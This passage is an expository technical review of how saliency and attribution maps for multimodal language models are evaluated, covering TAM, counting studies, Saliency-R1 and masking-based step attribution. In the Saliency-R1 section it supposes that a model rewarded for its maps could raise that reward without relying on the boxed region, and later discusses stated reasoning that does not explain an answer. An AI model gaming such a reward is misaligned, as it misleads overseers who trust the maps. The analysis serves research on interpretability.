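where $A_i$ is the map for word $i$, $k$ runs over the earlier words, $r_{ik}$ measures how closely word $k$ is related to word $i$, and $s$ is the scale that makes the remainder smallest. Together with a noise filter, this raised the maps' overlap with the named objects from 21.2% to 27.4% on COCO photographs.

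*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) attributes the interference to the state that produces each word, which already contains information from all the earlier words. This explanation holds for relevance rows but not for the maps that TAM corrects, because they don't use that state. If the image comes before the text in the sequence, its tokens can't contain information from the text, so the uncorrected map for "fork" is the same whatever the model wrote before it. The overlap must come from the image tokens themselves or from similar output weights for related words. Subtracting it makes the maps easier to read but doesn't show whether the model used the plate to recognise the fork.

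Li and colleagues measured only how well the maps fit the objects. They argue that masking tests are invalid here because the model writes a different text when the image is masked. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Saliency-R1* by keeping the original answer and measuring the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigned to it after the image changed. After they deleted the top-ranked 30% of pixels in COCO photographs, the normalised score was 73.3 for TAM, 73.5 for raw attention and 52.9 for AttnLRP, where lower is better. In the overlap test by Li and colleagues, on an earlier and smaller Qwen model, TAM scored 27.4% and AttnLRP 9.9%. As with CLIP, the method whose maps fit the objects better did worse on the test of faithfulness.

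### The right objects and the wrong number

A model can attend to the right objects and still give the wrong count. In the CLIP counting study, maps that covered every object served as evidence that the model counted. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) shows why such maps aren't enough to establish that.

The test pictures contained up to 50 separate shapes. The first were black circles on white, and later versions changed one feature at a time, either the shape, colour or texture of the objects or the colour or texture of the background, with every object in the same place. The prompts for the count ranged from "distinct objects" to a full description of colour, pattern and shape. With the simplest prompt, four open models gave the exact number in only 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of picture. Errors grew with the number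 of objects. On plain coloured backgrounds, the average count by Qwen2.5-VL-7B was off by 4% for fewer than ten objects and by 45% for 40 to 50.

The relevance maps, a version of the Chefer method that multiplies the last few layers, didn't show this decline. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL, the overlap between heat and objects followed much the same pattern whether pictures had fewer than ten objects or more than 30. When the objects had textures, more detailed questions moved the heat further onto them. Yet Kimi's share of exact answers fell from 27.2% with the simplest question to 23.0% with the most detailed, and its average error rose from 7.6% to 17.4%.

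We would expect this, because a number has no location in the image. A map that covers every circle looks the same whether the model writes 34 or 37. Written reasoning didn't make the counts more accurate either. On images with fewer than ten objects and plain backgrounds, the version of Kimi that reasons before it answers was off by 13.5%, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary version.

Sengupta and colleagues then changed the attention weights and rescaled them so that they still summed to 1. They used a segmentation model to find the squares that contained objects. The table shows how often two models gave the exact count on textured backgrounds.

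| Change to attention | Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% |
| Doubled for the whole image, all layers | 7% | 16% |
| Halved for the whole image, all layers | 10% | 20% |
| Doubled for the objects, middle layers | 11% | 24% |
| Doubled for the objects and halved for the background, late layers | 35% | 30% |

They conclude that guiding attention with object masks in early or late layers is the most robust of their interventions, but the gains are very small. The variant that worked best for Qwen3-VL raised its rate of exact counts by two points and lowered Kimi's by two. On real photographs, it raised Qwen3-VL's rate from 22% to 26% and lowered Kimi's from 16% to 14%.

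The fourth row is more informative. Doubling attention to exactly the right squares in the middle layers cut Qwen's accuracy by two thirds. This doesn't prove that the model already had enough attention on the objects, because it never trained with altered attention weights and the change may have disrupted it in other ways. But it shows that answers can get much worse when the model attends more to the right place, which would make the map look better.

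### Rewarding a model for its maps

Gong and colleagues trained a model to have good maps. They needed a map that took little computation, so they used only what each image token adds directly to a word's score through attention, which can be calculated without gradients. They summed these contributions over layers and heads and set negative totals to zero.

To trace image content that reaches the answer through the written reasoning, they multiply the attention from reasoning words to image tokens by the attention from answer words to reasoning words, for each layer and head. They use the product in place of ordinary attention. They call this a heuristic, and it is a loose one, because the product doesn't correspond to a route that information can take. Within a single layer, an answer word draws on a reasoning word as it was before that layer, so it can't pick up the image content that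 the reasoning word is gathering in that layer.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 272,881 examples of written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A response earned up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format and the share of its map that fell inside the box.

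The 7B model's average over nine benchmarks rose from 65.1 to 66.0 after the first stage and to 68.6 after the second. The map reward accounts for only part of this gain, since the same reinforcement learning without it gave an average about 1.5 points lower. The share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1% with the map reward and to 25.3% without it.

A model could learn to increase this reward without reasoning from the boxed region. The map leaves out the feed-forward layers, so if image tokens in the box added 2 to a word's score through attention and a feed-forward layer then subtracted it, the map would improve but the answer would stay the same. More simply, the model could write more words that name whatever is in the box. The training method makes the first strategy less likely because it only reinforces responses that scored well and doesn't adjust the weights directly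 to improve the map. This doesn't make the second strategy less likely.

Some evidence suggests that the answers improved along with the maps. When Gong and colleagues rewarded the model only for its maps, not for correct answers, its average score was only 0.6 points below the full version's and still about 2 points above that of the model that entered the second stage. But the first stage had left the model's reasoning long and repetitive, and the second stage made it more concise, which could have improved the answers wherever the boxes were.

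*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that trained question-answering models to be sensitive to image regions that people had marked as relevant. On a test designed to defeat guessing from the question alone, the methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Accuracy rose about as much when the models were trained on regions marked as irrelevant (48.0% and 49.2%) or on random regions. The gains came from making the models rely less on which answers were common in training, not from the marked regions.

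Saliency-R1 also improved on ordinary benchmarks, where the older methods lost accuracy. The same control, with the boxes moved to random places, would still be worth running. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not come from looking at the right region.

Gong and colleagues ran the deletion tests on the model before this training, so the tests leave the question open. A map that was faithful then may not be after training on 8,080 questions with a reward for how the map looked. They also tested the trained model by adding noise either to the boxed region or to the rest of the image. They report that it lost more accuracy than the original model from noise in the box and less from noise outside. The first result suggests that the trained model came to depend more on the boxed regions, and is better evidence of this than the maps. Their figures don't support the second claim, since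 the trained model lost at least as many points as the original in all four noise conditions.

### Checking a written step against masking

Gradient-based maps need a backward pass for every word, which is slow for reasoning that runs to thousands of words. *FastRM* (2024) trains a small model to predict the relevance maps. The small model is faster, but it reproduces any errors in the maps. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its predictor on the measured effects of masking.

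They divide the image into regions of similar content and block all attention to one region $R_k$. The effect on a step $S$ of the reasoning is

$$\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{t \in S}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid I, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid I \setminus R_k,\, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $I$ is the image together with the question, $y_t$ is a word of the step and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The written text stays fixed throughout. If hiding a region lowers the probability of a word from 0.8 to 0.2, that word contributes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

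The predictor is a weighted sum of each head's attention from a step to a region, with one learned weight per head. Kang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples, each with 32 random combinations of masked regions. Its predictions accounted for 65% of the variation in the measured effects. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, hiding the five regions it ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 1.00, compared with 0.89 for AttnLRP, 0.29 for average attention and 0.10 for random regions. The predictor took about 0.02 seconds per ten tokens, while AttnLRP took 2.6 seconds.

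Their other measure, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, is harder to interpret because random scores got 0.31, when we would expect a value near zero. The predictor scored 0.72 and AttnLRP 0.71.

With a map for every step, they could also follow how the model's use of the image changed as it reasoned. Across 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect chains, the maps shifted between regions about twice as much in the incorrect ones. A measure of this movement, taken 30% of the way through a chain, predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69 (guessing gives 0.5). However, some of the movement may come from errors by the predictor, which was trained only on chains that ended in a correct answer and became less accurate on incorrect chains starting about 20% of the way through.

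When models described objects that weren't in the picture, their maps tended to stay on one wrong region throughout, so a steady map isn't a sign of sound reasoning either.

Masking a region of the image with the text held fixed is a good test of whether the region helped produce the words of a step, but not of whether the model inferred the step from the region's content. Suppose a diagram labels an angle 40°, and the model writes "the angle is 40°" and then "so the angle next to it is 140°". Hiding the label may hardly affect the second step, because the number 40 is already in the text. The map would then be dark at the label even though the conclusion came from the label. If the map is bright there, the model may have calculated 140 from the label, or it may have recognised a familiar diagram and written the usual answer.

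Changing the label in the image to 50° and rerunning the model tests whether the conclusion depends on the image. Another test leaves the image alone and changes the written 40 to 50 before the model continues. If the model then writes 130, the conclusion follows from the written step. If it still writes 140, the model got the number some other way, and the stated reasoning doesn't explain it, however well the map fits the label.
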